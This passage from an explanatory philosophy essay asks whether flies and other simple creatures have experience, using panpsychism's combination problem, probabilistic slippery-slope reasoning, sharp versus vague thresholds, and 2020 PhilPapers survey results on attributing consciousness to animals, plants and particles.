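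Panpsychism also does little to settle whether flies have experience. Panpsychists usually don't believe that every object has an experience of its own. A rock may feel nothing even if its particles have experience, just as a football crowd doesn't have a headache even if some of the people in it do. Chalmers likewise preferred to say that a rock contains systems with experience. The question about a fly is whether there is something it is like to be the *fly*. To answer it, a panpsychist has to explain when many tiny experiences make up a larger one. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and it has no generally accepted solution. Panpsychists therefore still have to work out what flies have and rocks lack, and the candidates are the same as before.

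### A chain of probable steps

Clifford used gradual steps to reach the amoeba in 1874, and Chalmers used them to reach the thermostat. Such arguments can be weak even if every step is reasonable. Suppose someone is certain that dogs have experience and then moves from dogs to mice, from mice to fish, from fish to bees, from bees to snails and from snails to worms. At each step, she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the next animal has experience if the previous one does. The probability that all five steps hold is

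0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

So she should be much less confident about worms than about mice, even though no single step looked risky. The 0.9 is only an illustration. The step from dogs to mice should get more than that, and the step from fish to bees should probably get less.

Making the steps smaller doesn't solve the problem. If each of 100 steps has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is only about 0.37.

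The same arithmetic shows why we can fail to find a line that exists. Imagine 101 creatures in a row, each slightly simpler than the last, and suppose we know that experience stops at exactly one of the 100 gaps between neighbours but have no idea which. The probability that it stops at any particular gap is only 0.01, so we would rightly say of each pair of neighbours that they probably don't differ in whether they have experience, even though one pair does. Experience also can't be seen from outside, just as we can't see which wires in a row of 100 similar ones carry a current, so failing to see where it stops doesn't mean that every creature in the row has it.

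### A sharp line, a blurred one or none

One response to the chain is that experience begins at a sharp threshold. Chalmers finds it odd that adding one element could make the difference, but small additions sometimes have large effects. Adding a little uranium to a lump just below the critical mass, for example, lets it sustain a chain reaction. In a nervous system, one new connection could complete a loop, so that activity that used to die out sustains itself. If experience depended on such a loop, the line would be sharp without being arbitrary. Integrated information theory has a line of this kind, since Φ rises above zero as soon as two parts affect each other in both directions. A sharp line in evolution would mean that at some point a parent without experience had offspring with a little of it. This is less strange than it sounds if the first experience was very faint, since the two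 animals might then have behaved almost identically.

Another response is that experience has borderline cases, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Chalmers doubts this. Once we have counted a man's hairs, the only question left is how to use the word "bald", but Chalmers thinks experience is a further fact, which must be either present or absent. This depends on his view that experience is something beyond what the brain does. Someone who thinks experience just is a certain kind of brain activity can expect it to have borderline cases, as most kinds of biological activity do.

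People who like this response often confuse it with the idea that snails have only a little experience. Schwitzgebel compares experience to money. Someone who has only a nickel still definitely has some money. A borderline case would be more like a nickel lying on the table as a creditor comes to collect it. The corresponding case of experience is hard to imagine, and in 2020 Schwitzgebel knew of no well-developed theory of one. In a 2023 article he nevertheless defended borderline cases. He argued that we can't imagine one because whatever we imagine is a definite experience of our own, and that this limit on imagination is not evidence about snails. Waking slowly from an anaesthetic may be the nearest that people come to a borderline case, though nobody can report from a time when it was unclear whether they were experiencing anything.

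The remaining response is to deny that experience stops anywhere. This avoids both an unexplained threshold and the puzzle of borderline experience, but it means accepting that electrons, or at least thermostats, have experience. Thresholds and blurred boundaries are both common in nature, so the difficulty of finding a line is a poor reason to accept this. Someone might still accept it for other reasons, such as Strawson's.

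A person can therefore consistently accept that dogs and mice have experience, deny that thermostats do, and admit that she doesn't know where between them it stops. But her uncertainty isn't a reason to draw the line just above flies, because it could as easily belong below them.

### What philosophers believed in 2020

Many philosophers seem to hold a view of this kind. In autumn 2020, the philosophy database PhilPapers surveyed philosophers around the world who publish in English, and asked for which groups "some members" are conscious. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures for the 1,092 who answered:

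| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% |
| Particles | 2% | 89% |

The percentages for each group don't add up to 100 because some people were undecided or gave another answer. Support falls at every step, and there is no single point at which nearly everyone stops attributing experience. The same pattern would appear if each person believed in a sharp line but put it in a different place, so it doesn't show that experience itself fades in this way.

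Most of the respondents weren't specialists in animal minds, and only about a quarter of the philosophers PhilPapers invited completed the survey. The figures also predate the New York Declaration and much of the recent work on bees. In a 2023 survey of 100 researchers who study animal behaviour, Marcela Benítez and colleagues found that about two thirds ascribed emotions to at least some insects. The two results don't show that opinion has shifted, because Benítez's team asked a different group a different question, and a researcher can use "emotion" for a state that guides behaviour whether or not the animal feels it.
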